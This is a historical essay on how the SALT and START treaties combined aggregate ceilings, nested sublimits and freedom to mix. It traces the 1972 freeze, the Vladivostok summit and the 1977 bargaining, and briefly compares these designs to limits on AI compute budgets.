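# Aggregate ceilings, nested sublimits and freedom to mix, from SALT II and START to AI compute limits

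## The weapons, the units and the three kinds of limit

SALT II and START I were agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It never entered into force, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, superseded it in 1991. Both treaties set one total for each side's long-range forces, put smaller limits inside that total on the weapons that worried negotiators most, and left each government to choose the rest of its mix. Anyone who wants to limit the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) faces a similar choice of design.

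### What the two sides counted

Three kinds of weapon could carry a nuclear warhead between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first was the intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which both sides kept mostly in underground silos. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets the range threshold for an ICBM at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The second was the submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM. The third was the heavy bomber. The negotiators listed heavy bombers by name (the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types) and added any bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. A cruise missile flies through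 the atmosphere on lift, as an aircraft does, and is called an air-launched cruise missile, or ALCM, if an aircraft launches it.

The common unit was the delivery vehicle, which meant one missile launcher (a silo or a submarine tube) or one heavy bomber. Launchers were easier to verify than missiles or warheads because each side checked the other largely by satellite photography, and a silo is hard to hide.

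The United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Such a missile carries several warheads, each sent to its own target. This exposed a weakness in the unit, because a launcher counted as one delivery vehicle whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. Satellites also could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The negotiators therefore needed a counting rule, which determines which items count against a limit and for how much. According to a short history of the treaty by the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed that once either side had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it actually carried.

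Size mattered as well as number. A missile's throw-weight is the useful load it can lift, which includes the warheads, the guidance, and the device that releases the warheads one by one. In a paper from the SALT II years that appeared online much later, Friel (2012) put the throw-weight of the main Soviet missiles at three and a half to ten times that of the American Minuteman, with 7,000 pounds for the "light" missiles and 15,000 to 20,000 pounds for the "heavy" ones. The treaty set the boundary between light and heavy at the largest light missile then in service, which an agreed statement reproduced by Law Insider identifies as the Soviet SS-19. The statement also lists the SS-18 as the heaviest of the heavy missiles, and in practice "heavy missile" meant the SS-18.

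### Why large MIRVed ICBMs caused the most alarm

In this literature, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. In the 1960s, silo-based missiles looked safe from a first strike. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) explains that an attacker had to use at least one missile on each enemy silo, and some would fail or miss, so the attacker would use up its own missiles faster than it destroyed the enemy's.

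Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker that fires all its missiles has none left, while the victim still has about 300. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, the attacker can aim two at every silo by firing only 200 missiles. Assuming the failures are independent, both warheads fail at 9 percent of the silos, so the victim keeps about 90 missiles and the attacker still has 800. American writers made this kind of calculation in the late 1970s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a claim that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100 warheads, almost exactly two for each of the 1,054 American silos.

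To destroy a silo, a warhead also has to land close enough with enough force. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads fall. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a one-megaton warhead had less than an even chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch if its accuracy was 1,200 feet, and almost a 90 percent chance if it was 600 feet. A 20-kiloton warhead, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, had less than a 20 percent chance even at 600 feet. Large throw-weight helped because it let a missile carry many powerful warheads.

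The other two kinds of weapon were poorly suited to this job. The American Poseidon SLBM carried ten warheads, but each had a yield of only about 40 kilotons. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense in the mid-1970s, dismissed it as useless against Soviet silos, according to *SALT II*, the official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Bombers took hours to arrive, and by then the missiles in the silos could have been launched. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) adds that shooting down a single bomber destroys every weapon aboard.

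A MIRVed missile in a silo is a tempting target as well as a threat, because two incoming warheads can destroy ten. If both sides rely on such missiles, then in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses them.

The danger to American ICBMs was smaller than many Americans feared. The explosion of one warhead can wreck the next one to arrive, an effect called fratricide, which probably limited an attacker to one or two explosions per silo. Allowing for that, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Soviet missiles then entering service could destroy some 40 to 60 percent of American ICBMs. It put the figure above 90 percent only for a future missile accurate to 600 feet. Even after a complete surprise attack with such missiles, the United States would have kept more than 4,500 warheads, nearly all of them on submarines and bombers. Podvig's work in Soviet archives also suggests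 that the danger was overestimated. American intelligence credited the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, put it at 350 to 400 metres. Missiles as accurate as the American estimate did not enter service until 1988. The negotiators had only the estimates to work from, because the archives opened decades later.

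### Two forces of different shape

The Soviet Union kept most of its striking power on land, while the United States spread its own across submarines, bombers and silos, an arrangement known as the triad. The Congressional Budget Office's projections for the mid-1980s show how much the two forces differed.

| | US delivery vehicles | US warheads | Soviet delivery vehicles | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
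| ICBMs | 1,054 | 2,154 (15%) | 1,398 | 6,654 (80%) |
| SLBMs | 736 | 6,560 (47%) | 900 | 1,500 (18%) |
| Bombers | 390 | 5,190 (37%) | 140 | 140 (2%) |
| Total | 2,180 | 13,904 | 2,438 | 8,294 |

Bombs and short-range missiles aboard bombers count as warheads here. The American row for bombers includes 60 medium-range FB-111s, and the Soviet row leaves out the Backfire, a bomber whose status the two sides disputed. The Soviet column was a guess at the force the Soviet Union would have had without a treaty, which was larger than any likely agreement would have allowed.

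The two forces look similar when counted by delivery vehicles, with ICBMs making up 48 percent of one and 57 percent of the other, but very different when counted by warheads. The CIA had already warned in 1976 that counting delivery vehicles alone could not show whether a force was adequate.

The difference arose partly because American planners feared a surprise attack above all and wanted three forces with different weaknesses, so that no single attack or technical failure could disable them all. They kept about half of their missile submarines at sea at any time. Soviet planners seem to have expected warning before a war, and kept no more than 15 percent of theirs on patrol. Soviet submarines also had poor access to the open ocean and made more noise than American ones once they got there. The CIA admitted that it did not know why the Soviet Union had built the very large SS-9 missile,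 the forerunner of the SS-18. Soviet designers might have wanted to make up for poor accuracy, to match the big American Titan II, or to threaten missile silos.

According to Podvig, the Soviet leadership chose MIRVed missiles in hardened silos after a long internal quarrel around 1970, so that enough of them would survive an attack to strike back. The same missiles looked like first-strike weapons to American officials.

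### Ceilings, sublimits and sizes

An aggregate ceiling limits the combined total of several kinds of item. A nested sublimit is a lower limit on a subset of the items counted under a wider limit. A size limit restricts how large any single item may be. Freedom to mix is the right to choose any combination of items that stays within the ceiling and its sublimits. The SALT II negotiators wrote that right into the treaty twice, once for the overall total and once for the sublimits.

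Take an invented treaty over two kinds of item, A and B, where some As are large. Each party may hold 100 items in all. At most 60 may be As, and at most 20 of those may be large As. In symbols, with L for large As, S for smaller As and B for the rest:

- L ≤ 20
- L + S ≤ 60
- L + S + B ≤ 100

Each line contains the one before it, so the limits are nested. A large A counts toward all three limits, while a B counts only toward the last.

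Two other treaties are useful for comparison. One sets separate quotas of 20 large As, 40 smaller As and 40 Bs, and the other sets only a total limit of 100.

| Large A | Smaller A | B | Total | Separate quotas | Nested limits | Bare total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 5 | 55 | 40 | 100 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
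| 20 | 40 | 10 | 70 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 21 | 39 | 10 | 70 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

Headroom is the gap between what a party holds and what a limit allows. A party can use headroom under an inner limit to hold more of the less restricted items, as the second and third rows show. A party with only 5 large As has 15 places spare under the innermost limit and can fill them with smaller As. A party with no large As and 30 smaller ones can fill the remaining places with Bs, up to the full 100. Headroom under an outer limit does not let a party exceed an inner one. The party in the fifth row holds only 70 items, which leaves 30 places spare under the outer ceiling, but it still cannot hold a twenty-first large A.

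The nested limits allow every mix that the quotas allow, and the bare total allows every mix that the nested limits allow.

The three inequalities don't limit the size of each item, so a party could keep its 20 large As and make each one twice as big. A size limit, such as a rule that no item may weigh more than ten tonnes, would prevent this, and a party could break it with a single item. Under SALT II's size limit for ICBMs, neither side could test or deploy one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest already in service. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, which limits size by another measure.

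### Why unlike forces suit this form

If Washington and Moscow had set equal quotas for each weapon at the lower of the two figures in the table above, each side would have had to cut the weapons in which it led. The Soviet Union would have given up 344 ICBM launchers and 164 submarine tubes, and the United States 250 bombers. Quotas at the higher figures would have avoided these cuts but allowed the United States to build 344 more ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union 250 more bombers. Unequal quotas could have matched the existing forces exactly, but they would have written one side's lead in a given weapon into a treaty, and American defence officials strongly resisted any such record of Soviet advantage. Either kind of quota would also have left little room to adapt, because a government that found its silos growing vulnerable could not have moved the same number of weapons to sea.

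A total alone solves all of those problems but does not address the main American fear. Under an equal count of delivery vehicles, Soviet planners could have put MIRVs on every ICBM they had. Schlesinger argued that equality in launchers, or even in warheads, would not make American forces secure while Soviet throw-weight stayed so much larger. The American negotiators entered the talks in 1972 asking for equal totals with freedom to mix, and their government also wanted restraint on the big Soviet missiles.

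Nested limits let both sides have some of what they wanted. They could claim equality, since the numbers were the same for each, and still keep very different forces. Once a party reaches a sublimit, it can use the rest of its allowance only for weapons that the other side fears less.

Nested limits are not neutral, because someone has to choose which subsets get a limit of their own. The Congressional Budget Office projected that MIRVed ICBMs would carry about three-quarters of Soviet warheads and about an eighth of American ones, while ALCMs would make up nearly a quarter of the American total and none of the Soviet. The same numerical limit could therefore constrain one side heavily and the other hardly at all, and each government had good reason to want sublimits on the other's best weapons and freedom to mix its own.

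AI computing raises the same design problem. A developer with a compute budget, a ceiling on all the AI computation it may use in a period, could use it all on one enormous training run (the computation that produces a model) or spread it over hundreds of small ones. If the largest runs carry most of the danger, a ceiling on the total alone does little to address it, but a size limit on each run would still allow any number of runs.

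## From the 1972 freeze to the equal totals of Vladivostok, 1969 to 1974

When the strategic arms talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, American officials were particularly worried about large Soviet missiles. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* recounts that the Soviet Union was then adding ICBMs rapidly, heavy ones most of all. Its ICBM force grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the negotiations, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, while the United States had stayed at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs since 1967. A State Department memorandum by Spiers (1970), *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, recommended keeping a ban on MIRVs open as an option and, in the meantime, seeking numerical limits that would stop the build-up of the SS-9, the forerunner of the SS-18, as soon as possible.

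The American delegation made a proposal along these lines at Vienna in August 1970. By later accounts, it combined an overall total with a sublimit on large missiles, which is the basic nested form. Moscow had a narrower agreement in mind. In June, Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, had told the president that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was one on anti-ballistic missiles, the interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, part of the State Department's published record, includes his remark in a source note. The two governments did limit offensive weapons in May 1972, but without agreeing on an overall total or equal numbers.

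### A freeze with a one-way exchange

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the five-year Interim Agreement in Moscow, together with a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. The agreement froze each side's missile launchers at the number already built or under construction, with one exception. A government could add submarine tubes, up to a cap, if it dismantled the same number of older launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures in the first, second and fourth rows below, and the other rows are calculated from them.

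| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos at the freeze | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM tubes at the freeze | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most SLBM tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| ICBM silos left if old ICBMs pay for all the new tubes | 1,000 | 1,408 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon in August 1974, rounded the Soviet total to 2,360 in his memoirs. Under the Interim Agreement, each side could exchange land-based launchers for submarine launchers, but not the reverse. Because the exchange left the total unchanged, the agreement amounted to an unequal ceiling on missiles with a separate limit inside it for each type.

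Washington had reasons to want the Soviets to replace old ICBMs with submarine missiles. The old ICBMs were large and sat in weakly protected launchers, so they were most useful in a first strike, according to the American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). The submarine missiles were too small and too inaccurate to threaten American silos. Moscow seems to have been content with the exchange too. By 1974 Kissinger expected a Soviet force of 1,400 ICBMs and 950 SLBMs, almost exactly what full use of the rule would produce.

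The agreement also restricted missile size indirectly, by forbidding either side to widen a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. Each side soon suspected the other of evading this limit. At Vladivostok in 1974, Brezhnev complained that American engineers were using spare depth in the Minuteman silos to replace a 35-ton missile with one of 120 tons, a figure he then changed to 135. Ford assured him that the United States was keeping to the agreement. During the same session, a Soviet general drew Brezhnev a diagram showing how heavier Soviet missiles could fit into existing silos if the gap between the missile's nose and the lid were narrowed.

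The agreement did not cover bombers or MIRVs, and Ford wrote in a passage reproduced in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control* that these omissions worked to American advantage. The United States had many more long-range bombers and had put MIRVs on almost half its missiles, while the Soviet Union had deployed no MIRVs. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the larger Soviet force.

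This argument was weak because it depended on the Soviet Union not deploying MIRVs. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, takes his title from a 1969 warning by Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, that the competition would move to any weapon system left unlimited. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. About two years later, the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed missiles with several times the throw-weight of Minuteman. Kieninger calls the American decision not to seriously seek a MIRV ban a self-defeating mistake. A ban might well have failed anyway, since Moscow would have had to give up a technology that it had not yet mastered and the United States already had. But the freeze pushed both governments to put more warheads on each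 launcher, because it limited launchers rather than warheads.

### The demand for equal numbers

A lead in warheads was hard to explain to voters. The day before the signing, Marshall Wright, a State Department official who dealt with Congress, predicted that only the most sophisticated 5 percent of Americans would accept the defence that the Soviet Union had been building missiles and the United States had not. He expected the rest to ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

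When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson of Washington State that called for equality in any later treaty. Jackson kept pressing the issue for years, and the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official record describes him as a constant thorn in the side of the White House. The amendment shaped the options Ford's advisers gave him in his first months in office. Secretary of Defense Schlesinger told him that unequal numbers would violate it and would find little support in Congress.

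The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* show that the demand for equality had little to do with how many weapons the United States planned to build. Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, expected the country to have about 2,000 missiles and bombers in the 1980s, against about 2,500 on the Soviet side. Ford asked what use a right to more weapons would be if there was no programme to build them or Congress would not pay for them. Schlesinger answered that the treaty would run for eleven years, and a later government should not be bound to an inferior number.

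Kissinger described three kinds of agreement. The simplest was an equal total, perhaps 2,000, with each side free to choose its own mix of forces. He thought Moscow would conclude from the offer that the United States meant to put MIRVs on everything, and would then do the same itself.

A second kind added a limit on throw-weight. Under a ceiling of 6 million pounds for all missiles, the Soviet Union could keep about 850 of its new SS-17s and SS-19s, at roughly 7,000 pounds each, but only by giving up every SS-18 and every submarine missile. The United States had about 4.5 million pounds, so the ceiling would not have constrained it. Schlesinger said that a limit on throw-weight would not hurt the American force, though a limit on warheads would.

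The third kind offset one inequality with another. The Soviet Union might have 2,200 delivery vehicles to the American 2,000, and the United States 1,350 MIRVed missiles to the Soviet 1,050. Fred Iklé, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had a version that gave both governments the same choice between more missiles with fewer MIRVs and fewer missiles with more MIRVs. He called it "equal rights unequally exercised". It was a neat answer to Jackson, since the treaty itself would favour neither side. Kissinger doubted it would work with Soviet officials, who in his experience needed to hear plainly what the other side wanted.

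He had already proposed several one-sided limits on them. In March 1974 he proposed equal throw-weight for MIRVed ICBMs, with no limit on MIRVed SLBMs, where the United States led. Brezhnev rejected this, fairly objecting that the Americans wanted no limits on the technology they were good at and strict ones on the technology the Soviet Union was good at. The Soviet side also refused a sublimit of 380 MIRVed ICBMs, and a split of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 700 for itself. Officials in Washington unanimously rejected the Soviet offer of 1,100 and 1,000 because it would have halted the American programme at once while the Soviet Union caught up.

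### Brezhnev offers equality

Ford and Brezhnev met on 23 and 24 November 1974 at a sanatorium outside Vladivostok. Under the compromise the United States had proposed, the Soviet Union would be allowed 2,400 delivery vehicles and the United States 2,200 until the end of 1983, with an American lead in MIRVs for the same period. By 1985 both would be entitled to 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev was ready to write 2,400 into the treaty for both sides as long as Ford promised in a private letter not to build the last 200. Kissinger said a secret letter would be dangerous at home and might not bind the next president.

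Brezhnev then asked about keeping both inequalities for the whole period. The transcript in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974) has Kissinger replying that, from a strategic standpoint, he would personally prefer it. The last 200 American weapons would be old B-52 bombers and Polaris submarine missiles, held in service to make up the number. Ford agreed on the substance and said he could not sell it. An unequal treaty could help to elect an administration less committed to détente, the easing of relations between the two powers. (Ford's memoirs have Kissinger urging him beforehand to "hang tough" for equal numbers, so perhaps he was being agreeable to his host.)

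Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, pointed out that his government had a public too, which would ask about American bases in Europe, the fleet in the Mediterranean, and British and French nuclear weapons, none of which counted toward the totals. Ford offered to stop using the naval base at Rota, in Spain, for missile submarines after 1983, and agreed that neither side would build new silos. Brezhnev left the room for a while, then came back and proposed letting each side have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles at any time after 1977.

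This met Jackson's condition in full, and Kissinger immediately asked whether there would be any sublimits. He reminded Brezhnev of three they had discussed earlier: 250 B-1 bombers, 288 launchers on the new Trident submarines and 180 MIRVed heavy missiles. The first two would have restricted the United States and the third the Soviet Union. Gromyko prompted Brezhnev to ask for complete freedom to mix, and Brezhnev did so for missiles. Each side could divide its launchers between land and sea as it wished and put MIRVs on either.

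Brezhnev did not extend the same freedom to aircraft. He said a bomber with one missile was different from a bomber with six, just as anyone who sees six bottles on a table cannot claim to see one. Ford replied that a heavy missile with many warheads raised the same difficulty, yet the Soviet Union wanted it to count as one. He proposed that the United States drop its limit on MIRVed heavy missiles in exchange for the Soviet Union dropping any limit on what bombers carried. Each leader was asking for a loose counting rule for his own side's best weapon and a strict one for the other side's. Brezhnev said he was tired, and they stopped for the night.

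### The limit of 200

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Ford opened the next morning with a concession. The United States would count every ballistic missile carried on an aircraft against the 2,400 ceiling if its range was over 700 kilometres. Brezhnev wanted stricter rules, which would count a bomber as one launcher if its missiles had a range of up to 600 kilometres, count each missile separately between 600 and 3,000 kilometres, and ban any missile with a longer range.

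Ford said his advisers would object strongly to a ban, but he could accept one if the Soviet Union limited its MIRVed heavy missiles to 200. The Soviets started arguing among themselves in front of the Americans. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, favoured the trade. Gromyko told Brezhnev that any limit on MIRVed heavy missiles was unacceptable.

Kissinger said it made no strategic difference whether the Soviet Union had 200 or 300 such missiles, but a limit on them would balance the limit on the B-1 and have great symbolic value in the United States. The Soviet Union could keep all 300 of its heavy missiles and put MIRVs on 200. Brezhnev replied that a bomber could fly 5,000 kilometres and then release a missile with a range of 3,000 or more from beyond the reach of Soviet air defences, which put the entire country within range. Ford did not see the difficulty, since every air-launched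 missile would replace a land-based one that could reach just as far.

Kissinger then said he did not believe Moscow wanted to put MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles anyway. The Soviet group conferred again, and Dobrynin told Brezhnev that Kissinger was right. Brezhnev, with Gromyko's support, said this might be true, but the Soviet Union should keep the right to exceed the number. Schlesinger had made the same argument to Ford about the American total, that a country should not give up a right merely because it had no plan to use it.

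After a break of almost an hour, Brezhnev summed up. Each side could have 2,400 launchers of all types, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed. A bomber would count as one launcher if its missiles had a range of up to 600 kilometres, and otherwise as the number of missiles it carried. There would be no limit on heavy missiles, with or without MIRVs, and no ban on air-launched missiles of any range. Kissinger said that weapons designers seemed to have won, though he had just whispered to Ford that he would bet any amount that the Soviet Union would never put MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles and that the United States would never build an air-launched missile with a range above 3,000 kilometres.

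He would have lost the first half. The Soviet Union went on to deploy SS-18s in 308 silos, and in the 1980s the START negotiators counted ten warheads for each. Ford's limit would have left 108 of them with one warhead each instead of ten, which is 972 fewer warheads on the most feared missile in the Soviet force. (The United States never put a long-range ballistic missile on its bombers, so Kissinger did better on the second half, at least if he meant ballistic missiles.)

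His other remark, that the number made no strategic difference, has held up better. Two hundred SS-18s with ten warheads each would still have provided almost two warheads for every American silo, and the limit would not have covered the SS-19s, which also carried MIRVs.

### High ceilings and a missing word

Vladivostok limited each side to 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. It set no further sublimit within the 1,320, so Moscow was free to base all 1,320 on land. The final treaty's separate limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs came out of later bargaining.

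Neither limit constrained either side much. The total was 400 above the force that Kissinger had told Ford the United States was planning, and about 100 below the expected Soviet force. Kissinger's figures imply an American MIRV programme of about 550 Minuteman missiles, 500 Poseidons and 240 Tridents, or 1,290 in all. He had put the Soviet programme at about 1,000. In a Washington Post article preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Strategic Arms Limitations Talks (SALT)*, Michael Getler reported that the Soviet Union would need six or seven years to reach 1,300. An arms expert told him that at such levels the motive for cheating "goes way down". The high limits made the agreement easier to verify, because a hundred hidden missiles would hardly matter. Brezhnev had told Ford on the train from the airport that the talks so far had achieved no real limitation and were spurring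 the arms race.

The public statement gave no figures. It referred to "equality and equal security" and to certain agreed numbers, because the Soviet side would not publish the phrase "equal aggregates". Kissinger warned that he would still have to tell reporters the totals were equal, or there would be a political explosion in Washington before Ford got home.

In December, Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed on a private note, an aide-mémoire, that recorded the figures. A former member of Ford's National Security Council staff described the note fourteen years later in the Los Angeles Times article *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*. The note counted every air-to-surface missile with a range above 600 kilometres as one launcher against the 2,400 limit. The American side had meant only ballistic missiles, which neither country had on its aircraft, but the note left out the word "ballistic".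 The rule therefore also covered air-launched cruise missiles, and the Air Force planned to put 12 to 20 of those on each bomber. At 20 each, 120 bombers would have used up the entire American total.

The former official never saw the notes of the meeting and could not tell who had made the mistake. The memorandum of conversation suggests that the word "ballistic" dropped out when Brezhnev summed up the agreement. Ford had used it when he made his offer on the second morning, but Brezhnev spoke only of "missiles", and Kissinger promised to set the agreement down exactly as Brezhnev had summed it up. Soviet negotiators in Geneva then held the Americans to the signed text. Henry Bradsher reported in the Washington Star that by March 1976 the United States was proposing to count each bomber, ship or submarine that carried cruise missiles as a single launcher, no matter how many it carried. Moscow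 had not agreed when Ford lost the election that November.

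## How the sublimits were bargained in 1977

When Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977, the Vladivostok totals were not yet in a treaty. Washington and Moscow disagreed about how to count American cruise missiles and about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that Moscow described as a medium-range aircraft but many Americans thought could reach the United States. Carter also wanted lower numbers than Ford had accepted, and in February he wrote to Brezhnev about much deeper cuts.

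In his answer, reproduced in *From the Journal of A. F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1977), Brezhnev wrote that the Vladivostok terms all depended on one another and that removing any important element would undo the rest. His example was the counting rule for MIRVed missile types, which Moscow had accepted only if the two governments also settled the cruise missile question.

He also argued that deep cuts would favour the United States, because the totals left out American forces near Soviet territory and allied nuclear weapons. If both sides cut their long-range forces, those uncounted forces would make up a larger share of what the Soviet Union faced. He was right about the shares, though Moscow also had many uncounted weapons within range of Western Europe.

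Cyrus Vance, Carter's Secretary of State, read the letter twice in front of Dobrynin. By Dobrynin's account, Vance then said that Carter still approached some international problems too lightly and needed a letter like this.

### The March proposal

Vance took Carter's proposal to Moscow at the end of March. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), a Soviet transcript, includes the text that he handed to Gromyko. It contained four limits, each inside the one before:

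- 1,800 to 2,000 delivery vehicles in all, down from 2,400
- 1,100 to 1,200 MIRVed missiles, down from 1,320
- 550 MIRVed ICBMs, which Vladivostok had not limited separately
- 150 modern heavy missiles, about half of what the Soviet Union was entitled to

Carter also wanted to stop both sides from improving their ICBMs. His proposal would have banned developing new ICBMs, modifying existing ones and deploying any on mobile launchers, and would have limited each side to six ICBM and six SLBM test flights a year. It would have allowed cruise missiles with a range of up to 2,500 kilometres. The Backfire would have stayed outside the total as long as the Soviet Union did not deploy it as a strategic weapon.

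The innermost limits would have constrained mainly the Soviet Union. The United States already had about 550 Minuteman III missiles with MIRVs, so it would only have had to stop adding land-based missiles of that kind, and it had no modern heavy missiles. The Soviet Union was still deploying its SS-17s, SS-18s and SS-19s, and would have had to keep all three types within a total of 550, including no more than 150 SS-18s. Lowering the limit on heavy missiles from 308 to 150 would have ruled out 158 missiles, which could carry 1,580 warheads at ten each.

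Vance had given Dobrynin a preview on 21 March, which Dobrynin recorded for Moscow in *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (1977). Vance argued that the limit on MIRVed missiles would cost the United States more, because it was far ahead in MIRVs. Kissinger's figures from 1974 partly support this. They implied an American programme of about 1,290 MIRVed missiles, 90 to 190 over the limit, and a Soviet programme of only about 1,000. But the Soviet Union was putting most of its MIRVs on land-based missiles, and the limit of 550 on those would have stopped it long before it reached 1,100.

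Vance conceded that the Soviet side would lose more under the aggregate ceiling. He put the American force at 2,150 delivery vehicles, and Kissinger had expected about 2,500 on the Soviet side. A ceiling of 2,000 would have removed about 150 American delivery vehicles and 500 Soviet ones, and a ceiling of 1,800 about 350 and 700. Carter (1977), in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, told reporters that deep cuts would affect both countries about equally, but the Soviet Union would have had to scrap more delivery vehicles at either ceiling. The two losses do become closer in proportion as the ceiling falls.

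Dobrynin asked what the Soviet Union would get in return. Vance mainly offered to give up the M-X, a large and very accurate mobile ICBM that the United States was developing. This was a serious offer, since the M-X would have threatened Soviet silos much as the SS-18 threatened American ones. But the Soviet Union would have had to give up missiles it was already deploying to stop one that the United States had not yet built.

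### Gromyko's refusal

Gromyko began the talks on 28 March by asking how much stability there could be between the two countries if each new American government could discard everything its predecessor had agreed. He had not yet seen the proposal, but Brezhnev had already laid out most of the Soviet case against it in his letters.

After Vance presented the text, Gromyko went straight to cruise missiles. He relied on the December 1974 note, which left out the word "ballistic". Vance said he had read the records of Vladivostok and concluded that cruise missiles had not been discussed there. Gromyko replied that he had been in the room and did not need to read the minutes. When Vance said he understood the note to mean only ballistic missiles, Gromyko called that entirely incorrect.

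He wanted bombers with long-range cruise missiles to count within the 1,320, with each B-52 counted as one MIRVed missile and each of the newer B-1s as three. He said that on the Backfire, Washington was offering to give the Soviet Union what already belonged to it. He then brought up the American forces near Soviet borders, which Vladivostok had left out, and asked whether Moscow had settled for too little. He was implying that he could reopen the agreement just as the Americans could.

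On 30 March, with only the interpreters present, Gromyko told Vance that the proposal rested on a violation of the Vladivostok understanding and that the Soviet Union could not accept it under any conditions. Brezhnev repeated the refusal that evening. Vance had expected objections to particular numbers, and perhaps some numbers in return. In his memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *January–May 1977*, he recalled his anger that there was "not even a hint of a counterproposal".

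The charge that Carter had discarded the Vladivostok accord was accurate. He lowered both of its limits and added two more inside them, including one on heavy missiles, although Brezhnev had refused a looser limit of 200 MIRVed heavy missiles in 1974. Vance also brought a second option, which kept the totals of 2,400 and 1,320 and left cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber for later negotiation. Moscow rejected this too, because it thought cruise missiles were already part of the bargain. Brezhnev had written that leaving them out would close one channel of the arms race and open another.

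Carter told reporters the same day that he meant to stay firm. He did not want to offer his proposals piece by piece, because in his experience the Soviet Union picked out the parts it liked and kept bargaining over the rest. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Carter let go of the bird in his hand while chasing a more wonderful one.

### What Moscow wanted for 820

In May, at Geneva, the Soviet side offered to lower the overall total by 150, to 2,250, if the two sides could agree on the rest of the treaty. The proposed sublimits changed in September, when Gromyko came to the United States for the UN General Assembly and met Vance on 22 September and Carter on 23 and 27 September. The table shows how far the numbers had shifted since March and where they stood the following spring.

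| | US, March 1977 | US, September 1977 | USSR, September 1977 | April 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 1,800–2,000 | 2,160 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers together | no limit | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 800, then 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Heavy missiles | 150 | 308 | 308 | 308 |

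By September the United States was asking for a limit of 800 MIRVed ICBMs. According to the Office of the Historian's record of 22 September, Gromyko offered 820 if the Americans dropped the question of heavy missiles and each bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as one MIRVed unit.

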